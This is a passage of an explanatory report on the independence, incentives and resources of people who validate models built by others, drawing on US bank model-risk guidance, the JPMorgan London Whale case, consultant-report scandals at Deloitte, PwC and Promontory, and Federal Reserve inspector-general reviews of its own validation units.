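# Independence and incentives of those who validate AI systems they did not build

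## What validation is and when it is more than a formality

Validation means checking whether a model does what its developer claims, where it fails, and which uses it is fit for. The validator is often not the organisation that built the model. For example, a bank licenses a credit score from a data company, a hospital buys software that flags patients at risk of sepsis, or a government institute tests a new chatbot before its release. In each case somebody has to vouch for a model that another party built and profits from, and that party usually discloses only part of what it knows.

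Who relies on a validation result depends on who does the checking. Large banks employ their own validation teams, whose findings go to the executives and directors who decide how far to trust a model and to the government examiners who inspect the bank. A hospital can test a purchased tool on its own patients' records before putting it into use. The doctors and nurses who respond to the tool's alerts depend on that test, and so do the patients, few of whom will know it took place. A company that wants outside assurance can hire an auditor, a validator who checks claims and practices against a stated standard and gives a conclusion. The company pays the auditor, but the people who need the conclusion are usually its customers, investors or a regulator.

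Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, with or without a formal standard. Some are nonprofits that examine the most capable AI models. Developers may rely on their findings when deciding whether to release a model, and so may outsiders who are worried about the release. Government institutes do similar testing with public money, mainly for ministers and officials.

A mistake harms some of these validators more than others. The bank and the hospital will suffer if the model is bad because they will use it themselves, whereas an auditor or evaluator will not use it and may need the developer's money or goodwill to get the next job.

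Bank supervisors have worked on this problem for longer than most. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on model validation in 2000. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve wrote with the OCC and sent to supervisors as a letter known as SR 11-7. It attributes model risk to errors in a model and to the use of a sound model for something it cannot do. A validator therefore has to examine how a model is used as well as the model itself.

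### The three parts of validation

The 2011 letter divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. An example with invented numbers illustrates each part. A bank uses a scoring model to decide on personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that they will default within two years.

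To assess conceptual soundness, the validator reviews the model's design, its documentation and the evidence for the methods and variables the developer chose. Suppose the developer fitted a credit-scoring model to loans a bank granted between 2015 and 2019. Before running any test, the validator can see two weaknesses in the data, which come from years of low unemployment and include no repayment records for applicants the bank rejected. The Federal Reserve warned about the first weakness in general terms, saying that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good times and that the available data may contain little information about bad times.

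Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. The validator checks that the bank has installed it correctly and watches for changes in products, customers or markets that could make it unfit. Suppose the bank begins to take applications through a phone app, and the share of applicants with almost no credit history rises from 5 to 20 per cent. No loan has gone bad yet, but the developer's data included few such people. The validator can benchmark the model's scores for the new applicants against a second score and look closely at cases where the two disagree.

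Outcomes analysis means comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans, and the score gave each a 3 per cent chance of default. The bank should expect about 300 defaults, but two years later it counts 480. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 17 defaults (the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), and the excess of 180 would be more than ten standard deviations. But borrowers do not default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once, and the developer may well reply that it was an unusual year. The validator then has to check which borrowers account for the excess. If most of it comes from the app's customers while everyone else repaid roughly as predicted, a recession is a poor explanation.

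In back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, the validator compares the model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developer did not use to build the model. The comparison has to match the forecast's horizon, so to test a score that predicts default within two years, the validator has to wait two years or use old data that the developer did not use. Until the validator can make that comparison, the bank has only the other two kinds of evidence.

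The Federal Reserve and the OCC expected banks to set "predetermined thresholds of acceptability" for such results. Our imaginary bank might have decided in advance to tolerate up to 375 defaults. At 480 it would have to act, perhaps by recalibrating the score (raising all its probabilities) if the score still ranked applicants correctly, or by rebuilding it if not. Without a threshold set beforehand, the bank could always argue that 480 is close enough.

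### Effective challenge

A bank can go through all three parts and still miss a fault, or find one and not fix it. The 2011 letter therefore has a guiding principle, "effective challenge". The agencies meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. They wrote that effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

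A validator's incentives are what they stand to gain or lose from the verdict. The Federal Reserve advised that validators should generally be staff who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. This is close to what independence means for any validator, which is having no stake in the result through pay, ownership, career, personal ties or a need for future access. The Federal Reserve also allowed developers and users to do some of the validation work, so long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional checks.

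Competence is the ability to find what is wrong with a model. In the credit example, it includes knowing that a sample of approved loans is weak evidence about refused applicants, which someone who only repeats the developer's calculations may never notice. Influence is the standing to get a model changed when its owner does not want to change it. The agencies considered influence when they judged a validation, looking for critical review by knowledgeable people and for actions that followed from that review.

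### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7 and issued a successor. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, for which the stated conditions are now expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to bring about change.

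The new text is looser in many other ways. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. They narrowed the word "model" to complex quantitative methods, leaving out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 they wanted banks to review each model at least once a year; now the frequency depends on the model and its use. They also changed "is warranted" to "may be warranted" in the passage on adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when results fall outside a bank's thresholds. They moved the emphasis from a bank's organisational structure to the rigour of the review, a change that is open to dispute. They still expect banks to validate the models they buy.

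SR 26-2 is guidance, as was SR 11-7, which described what banks "should" do. The Federal Reserve and its partners say in SR 26-2 that it sets no enforceable standard and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot object solely because a bank lacks independent validators, and has to show a broken law or an unsafe practice. It is too early for evidence, but validators inside banks will probably lose some influence, since they can no longer tell a reluctant executive that examiners will object to a departure from the guidance.

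SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a credit score built with machine learning but not to a chatbot that advises the same borrower. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

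The agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In September the umbrella group of state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October three federal regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The federal agencies have since proposed non-binding guidance on banks' dealings with outside suppliers and will take comments until 16 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *Four Federal Regulators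 Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*).

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's own examiners dated 4 November 2026, comes closest to filling the gap. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for artificial intelligence, adopted following a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC drafted it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it. Examiners are to look at what happens if a system fails and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than at how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation.

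The framework is permissive throughout. As the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The established principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and a bank may adapt how often and how independently it checks them. US bank supervisors have therefore told examiners what to consider for the AI models that now attract most attention, but they have not told banks what a validation must contain.

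### A working test

Because there are so few binding rules, readers need another way to tell whether a particular validation was worth anything. The test used in the rest of this report is whether the validation could have come out negative and whether something would then have changed.

Passing validation is informative only if bad models are less likely to pass than good ones. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models are bad, and that a careful validator passes 95 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad. Then 760 good models and 60 bad ones pass, and the chance that a passed model is bad drops from 20 per cent to about 7. If a second validator passes 95 per cent of good and bad models alike, 760 good models and 190 bad ones pass. The chance that a passed model is bad stays at 20 per cent, so a pass from this validator gives no information about whether a model is good, however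 long the report.

To be more than a formality, validation must also be able to change decisions. If the bank would make the same loans on the same terms whatever the validator found, its borrowers and shareholders are no better off than if nobody had looked. The change can be milder than scrapping the model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve listed responses including adjusting the model's output, restricting its use and relying on other models alongside it. A finding that the credit score is fit for existing customers but not for the app's new ones is a useful negative result.

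Validation may be more than a formality even if validators have passed every model for a long time, because developers who expect a hard review may repair their models first or never submit the weak ones. It depends on whether the validators would have rejected a bad model if they had received one.

The answer can turn to no in four ways. Three correspond to the conditions of effective challenge. The fourth is information, which the 2011 letter covers only with the word "informed". A bank's own team can usually get hold of a colleague's code and data, so the authors had less reason to set it apart. For a validator outside the developer's walls it is often the first thing to run short. The credit score with 480 defaults instead of 300 can slip past any of these failures:

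- **Incentives.** The validator's bonus depends on the growth of the loan business, or an outside firm hopes to win next year's contract. The validator sees the 480 defaults, accepts the story about an unusual year, and does not check whether the app's customers account for them. If this becomes the settled habit, the validator is in a state of capture: the conclusions follow the interests of the party under review.
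- **Competence.** An honest validator reruns the developer's tests on the developer's sample and gets the developer's numbers. Nothing in that exercise could have exposed the missing applicants, because the validator did not know to ask about them.
- **Information.** The score is a vendor model, one that the bank licensed from another company without its code or training data. The validator has black-box access, meaning that it is possible to send in applications and read off scores but nothing more, and the first loans are still a year from their two-year mark. A skilled and independent person may be unable to find the fault. That person can still write "could not determine" instead of "passed", and the Federal Reserve advised that senior managers should hear about such limitations in full before they rely on the model.
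- **Influence.** The validator finds the excess, traces it to the app and recommends that the bank stop using the score for customers without a credit history. The head of lending thanks the validator and files the report. This validation did come out negative, and the bank goes on approving the same loans.

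## Reviewers who yielded to pressure: JPMorgan in 2012 and consultants hired by banks

In January 2012, validators at JPMorgan Chase reviewed a new model for measuring trading risk. They found and documented serious defects but approved the model anyway. The model allowed traders to take larger positions, and they tripled a portfolio that went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The fullest public account is a March 2013 report by the investigations subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which collected nearly 90,000 documents. Four former employees central to the affair declined to talk to the investigators, who relied instead on their emails, recorded calls and notes from the bank's own interviews.

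### A broken limit and a convenient model

The losses arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, compare the simplest of these contracts to insurance, with one party paying regular premiums and the other paying out if a named borrower defaults. By the end of 2011 the portfolio's net notional value, roughly the amount of cover it represented, was about $51 billion.

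Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence, if markets behave as they did in the recent past. JPMorgan used a one-day VaR at 95 per cent confidence, so a VaR of $100 million meant it expected to lose more than that on about five trading days in every 100.

The investment office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. According to a bank slide in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a unit that broke its limit had to take "immediate steps toward reducing its exposure" unless senior people granted an exception.

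The traders wanted lower risk figures even before they broke the limit. Management had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio, sent the head of the office, Ina Drew, a plan to cut that total by $13 billion. Changes to models were to provide $7 billion of the cut, with only $0.5 billion of that coming from the VaR model.

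Martin-Artajo had given the job of building the new VaR model to Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders and had never designed one. Hagan adapted it from another model in about two months, and told the Senate subcommittee that he had felt "rushed" and "under a lot of pressure" from Martin-Artajo.

Replacing the old model was defensible. Hagan pointed out that losses should have exceeded VaR on about five days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. If each of 250 trading days carried an independent 5 per cent chance, the probability of that would be 0.95 to the power of 250, or about three in a million. Trading days are not independent, and a calm year may explain some of the result, but a fair-minded validator could have agreed that the old figure was too high. This evidence did not show how much too high it was, or whether Hagan's model was any better.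 Hagan had written that the new method would generally lead to higher VaR. When it produced lower figures, he did not know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

### How the model got its approval

On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits, where they stayed for four days. The bank's most senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, received notices of the breach. The obvious remedy was to hold less risk, but Irvin Goldman, the office's chief risk officer, told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the most important remedy was the new model, which was close to approval and would reduce the portfolio's VaR by 44 per cent. Martin-Artajo forwarded the message to Hagan and added, "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (Quantitative Research, a group in the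 risk division that worked on models).

On 23 January Dimon and Hogan each replied "I approve" to a request to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The request stated that the new model was awaiting approval and gave the expected fall in VaR. Dimon later said that such decisions normally took "seconds". The bank's leaders were therefore relying on the validators' approval a week before it came. If the validators had refused, the old limit would have returned on 31 January and the bank would very probably have exceeded it again.

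The validators belonged to the Model Review Group, which was part of the risk division and separate from the traders, as the Federal Reserve and the OCC had recommended the year before. Every VaR model was supposed to have the group's approval. The group noted that the office calculated VaR by hand on spreadsheets, a process it called "error prone" and "not easily scalable". It could do only limited back-testing because the office lacked the data for more. It also found mathematical problems, and asked the developers for a plan to fix each defect and a completion date.

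Nobody set the dates or completed the plans. The OCC later concluded that the plans contained essential requirements that the bank should have met before using the model.

The group also skipped a standard test, in which JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and examined any differences. The bank's internal task force found that the reviewers did not compare the two models' results. When the Senate subcommittee asked about testing, the bank's representative said the question "touched a nerve" and the bank was "not proud" of what it had done.

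On 27 January staff from the bank and the investment office agreed by email that they should start using the model "even before the MRG review is completed" if that month's tests looked all right. Three days later a member of the bank's model risk group (MRG) told the office it had approval. When the office applied the model to its 27 January positions, its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. Hagan mouthed the word "wow" when investigators showed him the figures a year later.

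It is hard to prove why a reviewer gave in, but JPMorgan's task force came close. It found "some evidence" that the review group had sped up its review because of the pressure, and thought the group "may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws". The emails show impatience but no sign of a threat. Some of the pressure came from people with "risk" in their job titles, whom a reviewer might have taken for allies.

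### From approval to loss

When the bank introduced the new model, somebody recommended lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million. The bank left the limit unchanged, and Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". Because the new model halved measured risk, the traders could now take roughly twice as much risk as before. By 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model, within the limit. Under the old model it would have been $192 million, about double the limit.

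The head trader, Bruno Iksil, later wrote that in January the need to reduce VaR had kept him from betting as heavily as he wanted. By the end of March the portfolio's net notional value had grown from about $51 billion to $157 billion. Reported losses had reached $719 million by then, $2 billion in May, and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

The defects the reviewers had listed turned out to matter. Hagan ran the model himself, and said he never got the money for a database that would have fed it automatically. He typed data into several spreadsheets each trading day, often for hours, and noticed only in April or May that the results were faulty. The bank's task force found that staff had changed formulas and code often and with too few controls. It also found a component that the reviewers had never tested or approved, and a spreadsheet error that probably halved the model's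 measure of volatility and so caused part of the sudden fall in VaR. The missing comparison with the old model would at least have forced somebody to look for an explanation of that fall. JPMorgan withdrew the model on 10 May and went back to the old one.

The Senate subcommittee concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model, but that may slightly overstate the reviewers' responsibility for the loss. The investment office broke its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limit. Another risk measure showed in late February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a bad year, and a senior risk manager in the office said the numbers looked like "garbage". If the Model Review Group had refused to approve the model, Dimon might have signed another extension.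 But he would have had to keep signing them, for a larger figure each time. The approval made further extensions unnecessary because the breach no longer appeared in the daily reports.

JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to give traders more room for risk. It said the project had taken more than a year and was meant to produce more accurate figures and prepare for new international capital rules. Much of that may be true, since the office began the project in 2011, well before it broke the limit. But it does not explain the rush in January, which is fairly plain from the emails. An OCC model specialist told the investigators it was "no coincidence" that the model arrived while the traders were adding positions. Dimon himself told Congress that the new model "allowed them to take more risk and it contributed to what happened".

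### The supervisor who received the emails

The OCC had an examiner-in-charge assigned to JPMorgan, so someone outside the bank could have caught the mistake. The bank sent the agency copies of its internal emails about the model change at the time, along with routine notices that the office's measured risk would drop sharply. The OCC asked no questions and did not react to the reports of broken limits.

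JPMorgan deserves part of the blame. It told the OCC in January that it planned to shrink the portfolio, and it left important data on the investment office out of its regular reports in February and March. Still, an examiner could have asked how the office had halved its risk overnight without knowing anything about credit derivatives.

In November 2012 the OCC called the bank's management of VaR models "weak" and "an unsafe and unsound banking practice". Michael Sullivan, an OCC deputy comptroller, said that without the hurried approval the traders would have had to cut their risk, and that the reviewers should have held firm when the pressure rose. An internal review also faulted the OCC for not investigating the breaches. In autumn 2013 American and British regulators fined the bank a total of $1.02 billion over the affair, according to Zeissler and colleagues.

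Under the 2026 guidance on models, examiners can still act on two grounds, one of which is "unsafe or unsound" practice. The JPMorgan case suggests that they can use this ground in practice, but the OCC did so there only after the bank had lost the money.

### Consultants whom the bank chose and paid

An outside firm does not report to anyone in the bank's trading arm, but the bank is still its client. Between 2013 and 2015 the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, took action against three consulting firms over reports they had written about banks. The consultants were examining payments and money-laundering controls rather than models, but they were in the position of a hired auditor because a regulator relied on a report that the bank under review paid for.

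Each case involved American sanctions on countries such as Iran and Sudan. Banks that move dollars through New York screen payment messages for the names of sanctioned countries and people. A bank can avoid the screening by removing those names from the message or routing the payment so that they do not appear.

In 2004 regulators required Standard Chartered, a British bank, to hire an independent consultant to review money-laundering controls at its New York branch. The bank chose Deloitte Financial Advisory Services. Deloitte drafted a recommendation about how banks could manipulate wire messages, or "cover payments", to evade controls on dollar transfers, but removed it from the final report. New York State found that Deloitte did so mainly because Standard Chartered objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*. A senior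 Deloitte employee also sent the bank two confidential reports about other clients, in breach of state law.

In 2012 Standard Chartered settled charges that it had handled about 59,000 payments, worth some $250 billion, for Iranian customers between 2001 and 2007. One way it hid its conduct was by using cover payments (Zagaris (2016)). The advice Deloitte deleted was about this technique, which the bank was using at the time.

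Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed to a one-year suspension from consulting for banks that the department regulated. In 2012 it had called the accusations "unsupported by the facts", according to PYMNTS's *Deloitte Faces $10 Million Fine, One-Year Ban*. After the settlement, Deloitte stressed that investigators had found no evidence that it knew of any violation by the bank or helped to conceal one. The department's complaint, however, was that Deloitte had let the bank decide what the regulator would read.

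In 2007 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired a PwC unit to search its past payments for dealings with sanctioned countries. The bank was going to report the results to its regulators, who would use them to help set its fine, so it stood to gain if PwC found few such dealings (Posner 2014). Eleven months into the twelve-month job, PwC discovered that the bank had instructed employees to strip incriminating details from wire messages. Weeks earlier, the bank had told regulators that it had no such policy.

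PwC recognized that if staff had removed the telltale details, its search of the messages might miss payments. It wrote in a draft that, had it known earlier, "we would have used a different approach in completing this project". The bank asked PwC to remove this statement. In the final report, PwC wrote that the instructions "would not have impacted the completeness of the data" and that its method was appropriate, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers Unit Fined for Improperly Altering a Report*.

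At the bank's request, PwC also cut most of its discussion of the stripping, along with a translation in which the bank referred to "enemy countries" and several questions that PwC had thought necessary to consider. It replaced "Special Instruction", a phrase with a recognised meaning for regulators, with the bland "Written Instruction". It also cut a section on stray characters in the messages. Spellings such as "SUD#AN" had got past PwC's own filter and hidden at least several transactions. The regulators never saw this direct evidence that the count was incomplete.

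Posner notes that a careful reader of the final report could still have learned that some written instructions existed, and that the regulator apparently found no violation of law. PwC nonetheless paid $25 million, and its unit accepted a two-year suspension from consulting for banks the department regulates. The department also criticised emails in which a PwC director appeared to put the client's satisfaction ahead of objective inquiry. Nobody at the firm objected at the time, and by 2014 the director had become a partner. PwC withheld more than 20 per cent of the director's pay after the investigation exposed the conduct, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015).

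The department fined the client bank far more, $315 million, in November 2014 "for pressuring its consultant to water down a supposedly objective report", according to the Bank of England's *PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited* (2017). The bank's anti-money-laundering compliance officer, who allegedly persuaded PwC to soften the report, resigned (American Banker's *Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi to Pay $315M to N.Y. Regulator*).

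**Promontory.** Standard Chartered's lawyers engaged Promontory Financial Group in 2010 to identify the bank's past dealings with sanctioned parties. A former head of the OCC had founded the firm, and many of its staff were former regulators. It earned $54.5 million from the project. According to Zagaris, the department found that Promontory had made changes to "soften" and "tone down" its reports, sometimes on instructions from the bank or its lawyers and sometimes on its own initiative. It left out timelines that would have indicated rising violations. At the request of the bank's lawyers, it relabeled a group of "potential violations" as payments with a link to the United States for which it had identified no exemption or potential violation. One of its managing directors had the heading "New Potential Violations" changed to "Highlights of Changes".

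Promontory fought back harder than the other two. It accused the department of "regulatory overreach" and of relying on "a handful of emails taken out of context". It said that it had reviewed about 131,000 transactions and that the department had identified "no substantive errors" after two years of investigating. Its lawyer also argued that the department had a conflict of interest because the department's former head had left to start a consulting firm.

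The firm agreed to pay $15 million and to take no new engagements requiring confidential supervisory information for six months. It had reportedly offered earlier to pay about $20 million if it could avoid a suspension and an admission of wrongdoing. In its agreement with the department, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), the firm conceded only that some of its actions fell short of the department's "current requirements", and no court reviewed the findings.

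### When a client may comment on a draft

Promontory's defence raises a difficulty for anyone who validates someone else's work, because clients know their own systems and often catch real mistakes in a draft. Daniel Fischel, president of the consultancy Compass Lexecon, which worked on the case, said that contact between consultants and clients is common and consistent with good practice (Compass Lexecon's *NY State Department of Financial Services Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (2015)). He is right about that, and a rule against all contact would make reports less accurate.

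But having no substantive errors is a weak defence for a report that others rely on. If the author leaves out the timeline, every number can be right and the reader can still miss that violations were increasing. Similarly, someone validating an AI model could give a correct average error rate and leave out that the rate had doubled since spring.

The department's remedy was to let clients comment but require that their influence be disclosed and recorded. Under the code of conduct attached to the Deloitte settlement, the consultant's final report must list everyone at the bank who substantively reviewed or commented on drafts. The consultant must tell the department about any material disagreement with the bank, and the two must keep a record of recommendations that the bank did not adopt. They must also disclose the consultant's work for the bank over the previous three years. The department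 meets the consultant at least monthly and may do so without the bank present. Promontory's agreement also requires it to document any change to a report that a client or its lawyers suggest.

These rules make quiet editing riskier, but the bank still chooses and pays its reviewer. The rules also depend on written records, and investigators will find fewer of these if the bank and its reviewer talk by phone or in person. One lesson drawn in the National Law Review's *Understanding the Promontory Agreement re* (2015) was that email is a poor medium for bankers and consultants to discuss regulatory strategy, and that telephone calls and meetings "still have their places".

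### Warning signs

These four episodes suggest what to look for in a validation, including one by evaluators inside an AI company. They cannot show how often reviewers yield to pressure, because investigators looked hardest where something had already gone wrong.

One sign of pressure on a validator is that management has planned on approval before the review is finished. JPMorgan set its temporary limit to expire on the day by which management expected the new model to be in use. If a developer announces a release date before the validator reports, and nobody has considered what to do after a refusal, the validator is probably under pressure, whether or not anyone intended it.

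Conditional approval deserves suspicion when the conditions have no deadlines and the developer faces no consequences for ignoring them. The Model Review Group recorded its doubts in a written list of defects but still let the traders use the model, so the list could be mistaken for evidence of a rigorous review.

When a result changes greatly in the direction someone wanted, someone else should explain why. At JPMorgan, VaR fell by half, and there is no record that the reviewers questioned the size of the drop. PwC first warned about its data and later gave an assurance that they were complete, without running a new search that could have justified the change.

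Giving documents to a regulator does not ensure that it will act on them promptly. The OCC had the JPMorgan emails in January but acted on them only after the losses became public.

The hardest sign for outsiders to see is the removal of a reviewer's statements about the limits of the review. Clients naturally complain only about passages that hurt them, so one-sided comments prove little. It is stronger evidence if the reviewer accepts every comment, especially if the deleted passages include an admission such as PwC's that its filter had missed "SUD#AN". Readers of PwC's final report could not have known about that cut. The department found it by comparing drafts, so anyone who relies on a validation should ask for the earlier versions, or at least for a list of the changes the client requested.

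## Validation units without enough staff, time or information

Validation can also fail when nobody is pressing the validators for a particular answer. In its yearly stress tests, the Federal Reserve uses models to estimate how much the largest American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help it decide whether to object to a bank's capital plan. An error in the models could therefore mislead it about many banks at once. It tested 31 banks in 2014–15.

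The Federal Reserve built its supervisory stress testing models itself, and a separate Model Validation Unit checked them. It had written its SR 11-7 guidance for banks, but the head of its supervision division expected staff to follow it too. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined whether they did. *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (OIG, 2015) reports that the reviewers were short of time, records and specialist colleagues. It does not suggest that anyone pressured them to pass a model.

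### Part-time reviewers and late changes

For the 2014–15 tests, the unit borrowed about 85 reviewers from across the Federal Reserve System, who did the work alongside their normal jobs. Some assessed whether a model was sound, and others checked the controls over building and changing it. They had two months for this, and later another three weeks to check how developers had dealt with the most serious findings.

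In March 2014 the unit noted that large banks generally employed full-time validators all year round, and called this the biggest gap between its own practice and the industry's. Another internal review that December found "fundamental weaknesses in key areas" of governance. The review noted that when supervisors found similar problems at a bank, they typically made a formal demand that the bank fix them.

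When the review period ended, the reviewers went back to their normal jobs, but the developers could still change the models with approval from the Model Oversight Group, which oversaw development. The validators received a log of these changes only after the models were in use. Several reviewers told the inspector general that they had been unable to check late changes before the models were used. Some checked them a year later, and some had not known that the models they had reviewed had changed. The unit itself found a "significantly elevated risk of error" in models with substantial late changes.

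Developers sometimes made late changes because a validator had found a fault, and the inspector general agreed that they needed the freedom to make them. But a correction can introduce a new error, and it leaves the validation report describing a model that is no longer in use. Nobody had defined which late changes were important enough to need another review.

### Few specialists and no feedback

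Very few people could review some of the models. One reviewer said that few people in the whole System had the expertise for a particular model, and that one of them, a colleague, was about to retire. The unit kept no record of who could validate which models, so it might not have known which ones were about to lose their only competent reviewers.

Many reviewers validated the same model year after year, and six of the ten reviewers the inspector general interviewed stressed that models need fresh scrutiny. The planned solution to the staffing problem was a much smaller permanent team, which would make it harder to rotate reviewers.

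The unit rated its reviewers after the 2013–14 tests but did not formally share the ratings with them or their regular supervisors. It sent the reviewers a standard thank-you letter instead. One reviewer's rating was low enough to require feedback before he did any further work. He said he received no formal feedback, and he validated a model again the next year. For reviewers whose pay and promotion depended on a different job, a thorough review probably had much the same consequences as a superficial one.

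### Problems that reviewers did not write down

Nine of the ten reviewers told the inspector general that something had limited their work, such as poor documentation, too little time or late access to data. Only three had recorded any limitation in the validation report.

One team decided not to test a vendor model, although SR 11-7 called for the same rigour with vendor models as with any other. A reviewer explained that the model was widely used and therefore trusted. The team also left this out of its report. Wide use is weak evidence because each buyer may assume that another has tested the model, and the model may suit other buyers but not this one.

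Senior managers, like the readers of PwC's final report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, could not see what the reviewers had been unable to check. PwC had cut material at its client's request, but here the report template simply had no section for limits on the validation. Reviewers could mention such problems in calls with coordinators or in a survey afterwards. By August 2015 the unit had added a section, with examples of what to put in it. The new section should help, but the template already had a section on vendor models, and the team that skipped a vendor model had not used it to explain why.

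The inventory of models was incomplete as well. It did not clearly show what each model was for, when it had last changed, whether it was working properly, or when validators had reviewed it and would review it again. A validation official said that the Model Oversight Group had always kept the inventory, but a member of that group said that it had kept the inventory jointly with the validators until recently.

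### The eight recommendations

The inspector general recommended that the Federal Reserve should:

1. work out which skills each model's validation requires, and track who has them;
2. make sure that models get fresh scrutiny over time;
3. give part-time reviewers formal feedback;
4. define which late changes are important enough to need validation;
5. validate all of those changes;
6. decide who maintains the inventory and how often;
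7. fill the gaps in the inventory, and consider marking vendor models, unresolved findings and risk rankings;
8. add a section on the limits of the validation to the report template.

Management generally agreed, and moved the work to a permanent team at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Open Recommendations Made to the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve* (2017) lists none of the eight recommendations as still open on 30 September 2017. The inspector general had thus accepted the Federal Reserve's actions within two years, but this does not show whether the new team caught more errors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made its own recommendations in November 2016 on the stress-test scenarios and the management of model risk. GAO (2020) still had five recommendations on stress testing on its priority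 list.

### Models that never reached the validators

The permanent team gave the stress-test models full-time validators. But seven years after the first report, the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) found that most models in another group, which supervisors use to monitor banks, had never reached that team. Some of these models grade each bank from A to F as an early warning of trouble, and the others rate a bank's activities as low, moderate or high risk so that examiners know where to spend their time.

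Each model had to go through a committee of supervisory staff before the Minneapolis team's full-time validators could validate it, so they could work no faster than the committee. By July 2022, only two of the 11 models in use had been through both stages, two more had been through the committee alone, and seven had been through neither. The committee's members were volunteers with other main jobs, and they had inherited a backlog of models older than the committee.

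Committee members explained the delay by saying that the validators put stress tests first and did not always have time for other models. The validators' leaders agreed that stress tests came first but said they had staff available. Whoever was right, the committee did not know how much work the validators could take on.

A surveillance group still checked these models every quarter by comparing their predictions with outcomes, which could have exposed a model that was clearly predicting badly. That group also develops algorithms for supervisors, so its tests were not a substitute for an independent review. The inspector general could not always tell from the documents whether anyone had warned users that a model was unvalidated.

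The record-keeping problems of 2015 had also returned. One of the committee's two inventories omitted all the models for planning examinations, and nobody had updated it since October 2020. The committee tracked findings in meeting minutes and on an internal website, so the inspector general had to search documents to learn whether anyone had acted on the findings.

The inspector general made seven recommendations, covering a timetable, a staffing review, warnings to users about unvalidated models, communication between the two groups, a complete inventory with rules for maintaining it, and a formal tracker for findings with rules of its own. The Federal Reserve accepted them all, and the Federal Reserve OIG's *Open Recommendations Made to the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve* (2025) lists none of them as still open on 30 September 2025. It does list a related recommendation about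 how supervisors use the models. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the inspector general had asked the Federal Reserve to assess whether the examination-planning models were appropriate for large, complex or fast-growing regional banks.

### How long it took to confirm repairs

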